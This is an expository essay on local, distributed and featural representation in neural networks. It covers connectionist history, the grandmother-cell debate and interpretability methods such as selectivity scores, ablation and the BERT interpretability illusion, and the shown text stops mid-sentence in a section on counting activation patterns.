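# Local, distributed and featural representation in neural networks, and how each is read for content

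## What does it mean for part of a network to represent something?

Local, distributed and featural representation are three ways an artificial neural network can carry information about things such as dogs or letters of the alphabet. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit (an artificial neuron). In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. In a featural representation, the network represents a thing as a combination of properties, such as being furry and having four legs, and each property has its own place in the network.

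The distinction comes from connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that grew in the 1980s and hoped to explain human thinking with networks of this kind. Philosophers joined in early because the distinction bears on whether people have anything like separate beliefs in their heads. It now also has practical importance for interpretability researchers, who try to explain what trained AI systems do by examining the numbers inside them, so they need to know what those numbers stand for.

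### Units, weights and training

A unit holds one number, its activation. Units come in layers: input units, whose values encode the material for the network to process; output units, where the result appears; and hidden units in between. Each connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number that gives its strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, nearly all networks compute activations on the same plan. Multiply the activation of each sending unit by the weight of its connection, add up the products, and (usually) squash the total into a range such as 0 to 1. Many networks also add a constant for each unit, the bias. In symbols:

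$$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\right)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of the receiving unit, the $a_i$ are the activations of the sending units, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_j$ is the bias and $f$ is the squashing function. If two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 2 and −3, and the bias is zero, the total before squashing is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

Training can set a network's weights. Backpropagation, one of the most common training methods, starts from random weights and a set of examples paired with the right answers. For each example, it compares the network's output with the right answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. After many rounds, the network may give the right output for both its training examples and new ones.

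Hidden units are harder to interpret than input and output units. The designer decides what the input and output values mean, but training sets no target values for the hidden units in between. The connectionist Paul Smolensky makes this point in a passage quoted in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990). Hidden units settle on whatever values help with the task.

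A layer's activation vector is the list of all its units' activations at one moment. Ramsey and his co-authors built a small network with four hidden units, and when they fed it the sentence "Dogs have fur" in coded form, the hidden units had activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12. One can treat this list as a point in a four-dimensional space, with one dimension for each unit.

### Vehicle and content

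Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate pattern of activations a "representation", whatever role it plays. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes this loose usage and adopts a narrower one from philosophy. In the narrower sense, a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system, and so to drive suitable behaviour. Whether any given pattern of activations meets this definition is an open question.

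Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. With the written word "cat", the vehicle is some ink and the content is cats. In a network, the vehicle might be the activation of one unit or a pattern of activation across a thousand units.

Within a network, only the vehicles have causal effects. A unit passes its activation along its connections in the same way whatever the activation stands for, and an engineer can know every number in a network exactly without knowing what any of them represents. The same content can also have different vehicles. One network may represent cats with a single unit, and another with a pattern over a whole layer. So, as Williams and colleagues observe, people easily confuse two lines of research. Researchers can ask which contents a model has come to represent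 (for example, whether a language model represents facts about its user), or they can ask which parts of the model carry those contents.

A network can represent different kinds of content. A concept, such as *dog* or *fur*, picks out an object, a property or a category. A proposition, such as that dogs have fur, can be true or false. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) illustrates why the difference matters in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and the list of active concepts is the same in both cases. Identifying the proposition still doesn't settle what stance the system takes towards it, which philosophers call a propositional attitude. For example, believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as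 a goal.

### Active and standing states

A network's activations change with each new input, while its weights stay fixed after training. Chalmers compares this difference to an old distinction in the philosophy of mind between occurrent states, which are active at a given time, and dispositional states, which are mostly inactive but can become active. His belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because he holds it even when he is asleep. When he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgment is an occurrent state. On his account, a neural network's activations encode its occurrent states and its weights encode its dispositional ones.

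Activation patterns alone could hardly account for both what a network is representing now and what it has stored. Ramsey and colleagues use the example of the belief that kangaroos are marsupials. Most readers have held this belief for years, though they probably hadn't thought about it that day, and the same is true of an enormous number of their other beliefs. A network has at most one activation pattern at a time, so its standing states cannot all be activation patterns.

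When a pattern is not active, though, the network keeps only the weights, the connection strengths from which it can produce the pattern again, given a suitable cue. *Distributed Representations*, the classic 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, describes memories in which patterns that are not active "do not exist anywhere". Storage in such a network is shared, because each connection strength helps store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place where the memory for one item sits.

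Saying that the weights contain a representation of Paris is therefore a slight stretch. The weights give the network a disposition, much like a sugar cube's disposition to dissolve, an analogy Ramsey and colleagues mention. The cube has that disposition even when there is no water nearby. An observer who records activations learns what is active on the inputs he tried. To say what the network holds between inputs, he has to examine the weights or try more inputs.

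### Three schemes on one example

Hinton and colleagues define a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. They define a distributed representation as one in which a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element takes part in representing many entities. A network that gave every animal its own separate block of fifty units would meet only the first condition, so its representations would not be distributed in their sense.

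The input code that Ramsey and colleagues used for their small network, which they trained to tell true sentences about animals from false ones, happens to contain both schemes side by side. Each sentence is a string of sixteen bits, one per input unit. The first eight give the subject and the last eight the predicate. With the bits grouped in pairs, the code for the sixteen original sentences looks like this:

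| Word | Half of the input | Code |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | subject | 11 00 00 11 |
| cats | subject | 11 00 11 00 |
| fish | subject | 11 11 00 00 |
| fur | predicate | 00 00 11 11 |
| paws | predicate | 00 11 00 11 |
| fleas | predicate | 00 11 11 11 |
| legs | predicate | 00 11 11 00 |
| scales | predicate | 00 11 00 00 |
| fins | predicate | 00 00 11 00 |
| gills | predicate | 00 00 00 11 |

In the subject half, the first pair of units is on for all three animals, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second pair is on only for fish, the third only for cats and the fourth only for dogs. The two units in each pair are always on or off together, so one would be enough. This half is local in effect, so anyone who sees the last pair on knows that the sentence is about dogs.

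In the predicate half, by contrast, only the whole pattern has content. The first pair is always off. The other three can be on or off in 2³ = 8 combinations, and leaving out the one with everything off gives seven, one for each predicate. None of these three pairs stands for a sensible property of animals. The second, for example, is on for paws, fleas, legs and scales, and off for fur, fins and gills. The code for paws turns on every pair that is on for scales or for gills, so a reader who took each pair for a property would conclude that to have paws is to have scales and gills. A pair that is off matters as much as one that is on, since the code for scales differs from the code for legs only in that the third pair is off. This code uses three pairs where a local code would need seven.

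Hinton and colleagues describe a local scheme as having a unit for each item, and a distributed scheme as having a unit for each of several sets of items. In a distributed scheme, the active units represent the one item that belongs to all of their sets. Fleas, for instance, are the only predicate for which all three pairs are on. Hinton and colleagues add that in a good distributed code, membership of one set implies something about membership of the others, because the weights can then exploit the regularity. The sets in the predicate code look arbitrary by that standard.

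Ramsey and his co-authors later added one sentence, "Fish have eggs", for a second network, and it breaks the neat pattern. Its predicate is 11 00 10 00, which turns on both bits of the previously unused first pair and one bit of the third.

The code used by Ramsey and colleagues contains no featural scheme, so the example here is invented. It represents the same three animals with one unit for *furry*, one for *lives in water* and one for *four-legged*. Dogs are 101, cats are 101 and fish are 010. The weakness of this code is that it can't distinguish dogs from cats, because they differ in none of the chosen properties. A fourth unit for *barks* separates them, making dogs 1011, cats 1010 and fish 0100. Unlike the pairs in the predicate code above, each of these units can be read alone. If the first is on, the animal is furry, regardless of the other units. The code can also represent an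 otter, as 1110, without a new unit, whereas the subject code of Ramsey and colleagues has no private pair left for one.

### The labels depend on what one is counting

The invented code is local with respect to properties, because furriness has one unit and that unit does nothing else. The same code is distributed with respect to animals by the 1986 definition, because a dog is a pattern over several units and the unit for *furry* is used for dogs, cats and otters alike. Whether the code is local or distributed therefore depends on which things' representation is in question, even though the network stays the same.

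McClelland and Rumelhart's model for recognizing printed four-letter words, built around 1980, shows the same thing inside one network. As Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) describe it in *Connectionism and the Mind*, the model has 14 units for strokes, such as a horizontal bar at the top, and 26 units for letters at each letter position, with 1,179 units for whole words in the layer above. When the second letter of a word is E, five stroke units become active: the bars at the top and bottom, the two vertical strokes on the left, and the left half of the middle bar. The unit for the top bar is also used for C and F, among other letters. In the letter layer, E has a single unit at that position. So E is distributed across the stroke units and local in the letter layer. Similarly, a word such as HELD is represented by a pattern over four letter units and by a single unit in the word layer.

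Hinton and colleagues were aware of this. They sometimes describe the active units of a distributed pattern as standing for "microfeatures" of the item, which makes many featural codes a kind of distributed code, and they concede that the distinction between local and distributed almost disappears in some models. Calling a code featural means claiming that its single units (or whatever other components one picks out) have contents of their own. The predicate code above, for example, is distributed but not featural. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* notes that older symbolic models, such as semantic networks and lists of features, also build many concepts out of the same features.

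This relativity follows from how distribution is usually defined. In *Distributed vs. local representation*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder recounts that people have usually defined it by the structure of correspondence between the items represented and the resources that represent them. If the list of items changes, the label "local" or "distributed" may change too. Van Gelder allows that this approach may be misguided and that the essence of distribution may lie in some other property. But an observer reading a network needs to know the correspondence, so "this layer is distributed" is incomplete until someone says which items it is distributed with respect to.

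### What gives a state its content

In the animal code, 11 00 00 11 means dogs because Ramsey and his co-authors decided that it should. McClelland and Rumelhart likewise chose the meaning of every unit in their model and set the weights to match. When training produces a network's hidden units, nobody assigns their meanings, so something else must determine that a state is about cats.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have many theories of what makes one thing represent another. Chalmers finds that most of them are based on information, use, or both.

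According to informational theories, what a state represents depends on what leads to it. A state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. For example, certain neurons in animals represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present, and did so in the environment in which the animals evolved. To apply this idea to an artificial network, researchers show it many inputs and see what makes a unit active. If cats typically do, that suggests the unit represents cats. The theories differ over which conditions are relevant. Teleological theories are based on the environment in which the system evolved or learned, while others are based on correlations in the present environment or on whatever normally causes the state.

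On a use-based account, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. The corresponding method is intervention, which means changing the activation and observing what happens to the output. If increasing a unit's activation makes the system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats.

Decoding and intervention can give different results, and evidence from one does not substitute for evidence from the other. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not produce the refusal, since something earlier in the network may influence both. Testing whether changing the layer changes how often the model refuses requires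 an intervention. Even a successful intervention only shows an effect under the conditions of the test. It does not establish that the intervention targeted *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work on new kinds of prompt.

Neither correlation nor use seems to be enough alone, and Chalmers reports that this is the common opinion. Correlation works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. It also has trouble distinguishing things that occur together. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things, and correlation can't settle this if every cat-shaped thing in the test pictures is a cat. Use does better with abstract concepts, but several contents are often equally compatible with everything the system does. Another family of theories grounds content in structure. On these theories, a network represents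 a domain because relations among its internal states mirror relations in the domain.

The word-recognition model is a good test of the two grounds because its designers have already settled what each unit stands for. Bechtel and Abrahamsen gave it the strokes for B, O and T and left the fourth position blank. The only word in its vocabulary that fits is BOTH. The unit for that word became active and sent activation back down to the letter units. After thirty rounds of updating, the unit for H in the fourth position had an activation of 76, against 80 for each of the letters actually shown. If a unit stood for whatever is present when it is active, this one would have to stand for "H, or a gap after BOT", which is absurd. It stands for H, and the network has filled in a missing letter.

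A defender of information can reach the sensible verdict by restricting the relevant conditions to complete words in good print, where the unit does correlate with H. A defender of use can point out that the unit's effects are appropriate to an H, because it supports words ending in H and suppresses rival letters. Either theory has to allow a state to be active when the thing it represents is absent. Some philosophers list the possibility of misrepresentation as a third condition on content. Chalmers treats it as a test that any theory should pass, which seems better, because the possibility of error doesn't determine whether a unit represents H or K.

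### What "feature" means

Interpretability researchers describe much of what they find in terms of features, and the word has several meanings. Williams and colleagues trace part of the confusion to vehicle and content. Some writers use "feature" for an internal component of the model, and others for a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Among the internal components, Joshi and colleagues distinguish four that currently go by the name:

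- a single neuron, as in early work that hoped to match units to properties one by one;
- a direction, that is, a fixed set of proportions among the activations of a layer, along which some property varies;
- an element of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns (a sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large stock);
- a node in a circuit, where a circuit is a part of the network that accounts for some particular behaviour.

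The autoencoder sense now dominates, largely because many units respond to several unrelated things and researchers suspect that networks have more features than units. Researchers in the neighbouring field of causal representation learning instead assume that hidden factors in the world generated the data, and ask whether a method can recover those factors.

Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for any subspace of a layer's activation space (a line, a plane or a larger flat slice), after an optional change of coordinates. By that definition, every layer has many features that mean nothing, and researchers need further evidence to tell whether a given feature is meaningful. Other researchers call something a feature only if people can interpret it. Two teams can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree on how many features a model has.

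In a featural scheme like the invented animal code, the most useful meaning of "feature" is a property that the network encodes as a separable component of its activations. Furriness is then the feature, and the unit or direction that encodes it is the vehicle.

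## How does a single unit stand for one thing, and how is it read?

The word-recognition model that McClelland and Rumelhart wired by hand is about as easy to read as a network can be. Its unit for TIME stands for that word because they connected it to T in the first position, I in the second, M in the third and E in the fourth. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, point out that the model's knowledge that TIME is a word lies entirely in those connections. Deleting the unit removes TIME from the model's vocabulary, though the model can still recognize the four letters.

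Even in this model, activity alone doesn't show whether the code is local. When the input is BLUR, the unit for BLUR becomes strongly active and the unit for BLUE becomes partly active, because the two words share three letters. An observer without the designers' notes would see several units active for one word and each of those units active for several words, much as in a distributed code.

Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, recall that early modellers often wired their networks by hand and, when they did, tended to give each meaningful thing its own unit. When a network learns its own weights, the modeller doesn't make that choice, so there is no record of what each unit stands for. In 1986 Hinton trained a network on the relationships in two families with the same structure. In some runs it developed hidden units with a recognizable meaning,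 such as nationality, generation or branch of the family. More typically, these features appeared only in the principal components of the learned patterns (the combinations of units along which the patterns vary most), not in any single unit.

Plaut and McClelland expect the task to influence which kind of code a network learns. Training tends to produce dense, overlapping patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English words aloud. When similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces, it tends to produce sparser patterns that overlap less and come closer to one unit per item. They admit that nobody had documented this tendency particularly well.

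### The dispute over grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a neuron that stands for one particular person or object. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether brains contain such cells. The name comes from a joke that the cognitive scientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, about a surgeon who cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing every "mother cell" from the patient's brain, then moved on to grandmother cells.

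The best-known evidence comes from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, while the patients looked at pictures. They first showed the patients many pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects to find the ones that made some neuron fire, then showed them several different pictures of those same people and things. Some neurons fired for very different pictures of one person. One fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name, but not for several other actresses.

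The neuron's response to Halle Berry's written name is striking because the letters look nothing like her face. But the experiment couldn't show that this was the only neuron that responded to her. It also couldn't rule out that the neuron would have fired for someone who wasn't tested, since showing that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything.

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers used findings like these to challenge the consensus in favor of distributed coding. He argued that a neuron can respond to several things and still code for only one of them. For example, the unit for BLUE also responds when the model is shown BLUR, but it still codes for BLUE. Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for". Their best guess is that he is referring to where knowledge about a thing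 is stored, whether in one unit's connections or across the connections of many units. Recordings of activity don't measure that directly.

They also use numbers from Quian Quiroga's group against Bowers. In 2008 the group estimated that a familiar item activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe. The region has roughly a billion neurons, so about two million help represent each item. The group concluded that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different items, but Bowers suggested that these items might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the underlying analysis put the share of distinct items that activate a given neuron at between 0.2% and 1%. If each neuron responded to only one item out of $U$, that share would be $1/U$. Setting $1/U$ to the low end of the range, 0.002, gives $U = 500$, but people can recognize far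 more than 500 people and things.

Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, defends a version of the localist view that is harder to refute. He defines a model as localist with respect to words (or faces, or any other kind of item) if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. The model can still have distributed representations elsewhere, and it can have several copies of each unit, so that losing one unit doesn't lose a word. The units can also respond weakly to other words.

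Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, applied this definition to a well-known argument for distributed coding. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys that were looking at pictures of 20 faces. They extrapolated to larger sets of faces and estimated that an observer who reads $N$ of these neurons could tell apart about

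$$3 \times 2^{0.4N}$$

faces with 50% accuracy. That makes 12 faces for five neurons and 48 for ten. With one neuron per face, they reasoned, the number of faces should grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, so they concluded that the code was distributed.

Page replies that a local unit carries information about faces it doesn't stand for. Suppose he has a unit for his great-aunt, who looked like his grandmother. It will respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother and hardly at all to a picture of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. An observer who knows only that unit's activation can therefore guess which of the two Page is looking at. Several units that each respond most to a different face narrow down the possible faces much further. To support this, he simulated a localist network using 110 faces, each coded as 50 numbers, and reproduced the kind of growth that Abbott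 and his colleagues had found.

The simulation undermines the inference to distributed coding, but it isn't evidence that monkeys use a local code. Page's definition also makes a local code difficult to detect. Every unit responds most to some face, so if a layer has far more units than faces, nearly every face could have its own unit by chance. To rule this out, Page requires that the unit's maximum response serve to signal that the face is present. Recordings alone can't establish this, because it depends on how the rest of the system uses the unit.

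Another argument for local units is that a network may need to hold several things at once. In the predicate code that Ramsey and colleagues used for their animal sentences, the pattern for scales is 00 11 00 00 and the pattern for fins is 00 00 11 00. If both are active together on the same units, the result is 00 11 11 00, which is the code for legs. In a local code, two separate units would be on, and they could not be mistaken for a third item. Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis made this argument in 2014 and reported that a network trained to hold several words at once over the same units learned units selective for single letters and words. Page cites their work in support of his own argument.

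This gives selective units a purpose, but a network can avoid the confusion in other ways. McClelland and Rumelhart's model has a separate group of letter units for each position in a word, so letters in different positions don't share units. How much a network needs local units therefore depends on the rest of its design.

Plaut and McClelland's deepest objection is that a localist has to say what the "one thing" is. This is easy for a grandmother, but they ask about a piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten for breakfast on 28 February 2009. He had never seen that piece before, so he can't have recognized it with its own unit. Perhaps he has a unit for toast in general. But breads, toasting methods and toppings vary, and however many units the localist adds, some unit will cover things that differ in a way that matters in some context. If every encounter with toast has its own unit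 instead, recognizing a new piece depends on many units together, and the code is no longer local. In a distributed code, similar pieces of toast have overlapping patterns, and the parts that don't overlap represent their differences.

Bowers replies in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory has only ever covered familiar items. Bowers, Martin and Gale, in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, likewise say the question is how the visual system identifies familiar things. This deals with the individual piece of toast, but the objection still stands because the reply doesn't settle whether the familiar item is toast, buttered toast or breakfast.

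### Four ways to read a unit

Researchers who study artificial networks have two advantages over physiologists. They can record every unit on as many inputs as they like, and they can switch units off.

Researchers usually start by looking at the inputs that activate a unit most. They run a large collection of pictures or sentences through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look for something the top ten or so have in common. They can also construct an artificial input that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

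A selectivity score replaces the researcher's impression with a number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience. They took the unit's mean activation for each class of input, such as cats or lorries, and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the mean for the class that activates the unit most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. The score is 0 if the unit's average response is the same for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one class. As Morcos and colleagues note, a unit that carries a little information about every class would get a low score, so a low score doesn't mean the unit is uninformative.

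Top inputs and selectivity scores describe what activates a unit. To test what the unit does, researchers ablate it: they fix its activation at a constant value, usually zero, and measure how much worse the network performs. The choice of constant affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation reduced performance more than setting them to zero.

The most recent of these methods, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, uses a language model to interpret units. The researchers showed GPT-4 passages of text marked with a unit's activations and had it write a short explanation, such as "words to do with cooking". A second call to GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict how active the unit would be on each word of other passages. The score depends on how closely the predictions follow the real activations, so a vague or mistaken explanation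 should score badly. The researchers applied this method to all 307,200 units in the main processing layers of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Most explanations scored poorly, but a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or better out of 1.

These readings can differ. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and it comes on for 95% of cat pictures and 5% of all other pictures, spread evenly over the other classes. In a collection of 10,000 pictures, 100 of them of cats, it comes on for 95 cat pictures and 495 others, so only 16% of its activations are due to cats. In a collection that is half cats, 95% of the same unit's activations are due to cats.

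| | 100 cats in 10,000 pictures | 5,000 cats in 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Cats that activate the unit | 95 | 4,750 |
| Other pictures that activate it | 495 | 250 |
| Share of activations due to cats | 16% | 95% |
| Selectivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between "it's a cat" and the unit's activity | 0.38 | 0.90 |

The selectivity score is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90 in both collections, because it compares averages and ignores how common each class is. The last row gives the correlation score for the explanation "this unit detects cats", which is high in one collection and low in the other. If the unit's activation could vary in strength and cats produced the highest values, a list of the ten pictures that activate it most would contain only cats, and a researcher relying on that list would not see the 495 other pictures.

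How to interpret the unit depends on what those other pictures show. If they are a random assortment, the unit may be a noisy cat detector. If they are foxes and fur coats, it probably stands for something broader than cats. If many of them are cars, the unit is what researchers call polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, as many units do. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

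A unit could still stand for cats even if cats make up a small share of the inputs that activate it. A kitchen smoke alarm usually goes off because of cooking, but it is still a fire alarm because of what people do when they hear it. Whether the cat unit is similar depends on what the rest of the network does with its output.

### Removing the selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used three image-recognition networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). In the two larger networks, they treated each feature map, a group of units that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image, as one unit. They ablated the units one at a time and compared the damage with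 each unit's selectivity.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it would do. In the digit network, the correlation between the two was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units made hardly any difference. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar for mutual information, a measure that also counts information a unit carries about several classes.

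Morcos and colleagues also examined batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations and usually improves results. It made the units of the CIFAR-10 networks less selective and the networks better at withstanding the loss of units. Morcos and colleagues suggest that selective units may even harm performance, and they warn that research focused on such units may mislead. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, so a unit selective for a feature such as fur or wheels could look unselective on their measure and still matter a lot.

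The later paper *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), however, reports that removing a single unit can hurt accuracy on particular classes even if it barely changes overall accuracy. As a control, the paper compares the units with directions made by randomly rotating the axes of the same activation space. The original units were more specialized towards particular classes than the random directions were, so individual units do have some special status in these image networks.

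But ablating a class-selective unit sometimes hurt a different class from the one it was selective for, according to the review of this research in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and gains on other classes could hide the damage in the overall figure. If removing a "cat unit" mainly makes a network worse at recognizing dogs, its top inputs are a misleading guide to what the unit does.

Ablation can miss a unit's role when another unit carries the same information. If a network has two cat units and either is enough, removing one does nothing, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had no role. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalizing selectivity during training, so that the network had to learn the task with less selective units. The results showed that networks don't need class-selective units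 and sometimes do better without them. This is stronger evidence than the ablations, because it is about what networks need in order to learn. But a network trained without the penalty may still use its selective units, even if it could have learned the task without them.

### A unit whose meaning changed with the text

Researchers have to decide what a unit might mean before they can measure its selectivity for that meaning or interpret the results of ablating it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a problem with this first step. They looked at the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. When they used questions from the website Quora, the top results asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the unit seemed to stand for song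 titles. When they used sentences from Wikipedia, the top results for the same unit were about historical events and began with a date. When they used sentences from novels, the top results described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

To see how general this was, they took 624,712 sentences from four datasets and ranked them by the activations of randomly chosen units. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Some sets held the top sentences for a unit, some held the top sentences for a random direction, which mixes all 768 units of the layer in arbitrary proportions, and some held sentences drawn at random. The annotators didn't know which kind of set they were looking at.

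| What the ten sentences had in common | Sets examined | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| They most activated one unit | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| They lay furthest along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Nothing, they were drawn at random | 29 | 4 (14%) |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore not due to chance in sampling. But random directions produced them as often as units did, so finding a pattern in a unit's top sentences is not evidence that the network uses that unit to represent something. The patterns also varied with the source of the text, and each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

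Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of the space, and within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. So the sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset tend to be near each other and share a topic, whatever the direction encodes. Similarly, someone who listed the northernmost towns in Italy might conclude that "north" means Alpine, while someone who did the same for Australia might conclude that it means tropical. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some found patterns about three times as often as others.

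The study did find some meanings that were consistent across datasets. The researchers split the sentences into fifths by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. By chance, 1.7% of unit-word pairs would show this pattern in any one dataset, but 23% to 30% did. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though if the datasets were independent, chance would produce that about once in 13 million pairs. The words were often very common. The frequency of "can", for example, changed steadily along 120 of the 768 units, which makes it hard to call any one of them the unit for "can".

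A unit that acts close to the output may be easier to interpret. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units that promote one particular next word (or part of a word) are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. In the study, the top examples for each unit came from at least two parts of a large, mixed collection of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still arise if a unit's highest activations occurred only in one kind of text. These units are more promising because an observer can check their top inputs against their effect on the output.

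### Single units in 2025 and 2026

BERT and the image networks of 2018 are old models, and interpretability researchers have largely moved on from single units to sparse autoencoders and other ways of finding directions. Reading units is still attractive because it requires no second network and so takes little compute. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) asked whether a simple search could find units that each respond to one concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave the model records of emergency-department patients and used the patients' diagnostic codes as the concepts.

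For every unit and every code, they measured how much the unit's activation revealed about whether the code applied. They then computed the share of all units that revealed at least as much about that code, and called the negative logarithm of this share the unit's "surprisal" for the code. With 12 layers of 192 units each, there are 2,304 units, so the best unit for a code has a surprisal of ln 2,304 = 7.74. A unit's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the codes. A unit with a nonzero surprisal for only one code would have a selectivity of 1 for that code.

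Most units were not selective for anything. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a last-layer unit associated with the code for congenital malformations when the model was predicting transfers to intensive care. Its surprisal of 6.13 means it ranked about fifth of the 2,304 units for that code, so about four others carried at least as much information about it. The best unit-code pair was statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that readable units can arise without anyone designing them, but they found no grandmother cells.

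Even the 0.73 depends on which concepts were on the list. Knauer and Rodner point out that shorter lists tend to give higher selectivity, and that the score doesn't account for concepts left off the list. Diagnostic codes also overlap, because the researchers used three levels of detail, from broad chapters to specific conditions. The problem with Bowers's toast therefore also arises in a computer model, even when every activation is recorded.

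Another approach is to build the meanings in, as McClelland and Rumelhart did, but inside a modern language model. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, proposes a "locality dial" that a developer could turn between local and distributed representation. It acts on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other positions in the text. The positions fall into blocks, each meant for one kind of content, and a penalty during training pushes each attention head to draw on a single block. Diederich derives a bound on the attention that leaks to each position outside the right block. The bound shrinks with

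$$e^{-\delta/\tau}$$

where $\delta$ is the margin by which the right block outscores the others and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply attention picks the winner. His suggested local setting has $\delta = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, which gives about two in a billion. His distributed setting, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, gives 0.9, which is hardly a restriction at all.

However, the proof assumes that the margin exists, and he left the empirical question of whether training produces one to later work. In *AILA*, Diederich (2025) followed with first experiments on a two-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. He varied the dial from 1 (fully local) to 0 (fully distributed) and reports the best compromise between interpretability and performance at 0.6, with 84.7% accuracy and a perplexity of 4.65. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and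 4.65 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely options.

These results come from a very small, two-layer model and don't establish that the same compromise would hold in a large one. The scheme is also local in a weaker sense than the word-recognition model. The blocks are stretches of text, so when a head attends to only one block, an observer can see where the model is getting its information. The hidden units that process this information can still be as polysemantic as before.

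## How does a pattern over many units stand for one thing?

Hinton and colleagues admitted that local codes are easier to understand and build by hand than distributed codes, in which items share units. They defended distributed codes because these can use the same hardware more efficiently. The simplest way to see this is to count the possible patterns.

### What twenty units can represent

Take twenty units that can each be on or off. If each item has one unit, they can represent 20 items. If each item has a pattern with exactly five units on, the number of patterns is the number of ways to choose five units from twenty:

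$$\binom{20}{5} = \frac{20\cdot 19\cdot 18\cdot 17\cdot 16}{5\cdot 4\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 1} = 15{,}504$$

If any combination is allowed, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, including the one with everything off.

Hinton and colleagues explain the gain in terms of information. A unit that is on with probability $p$ carries

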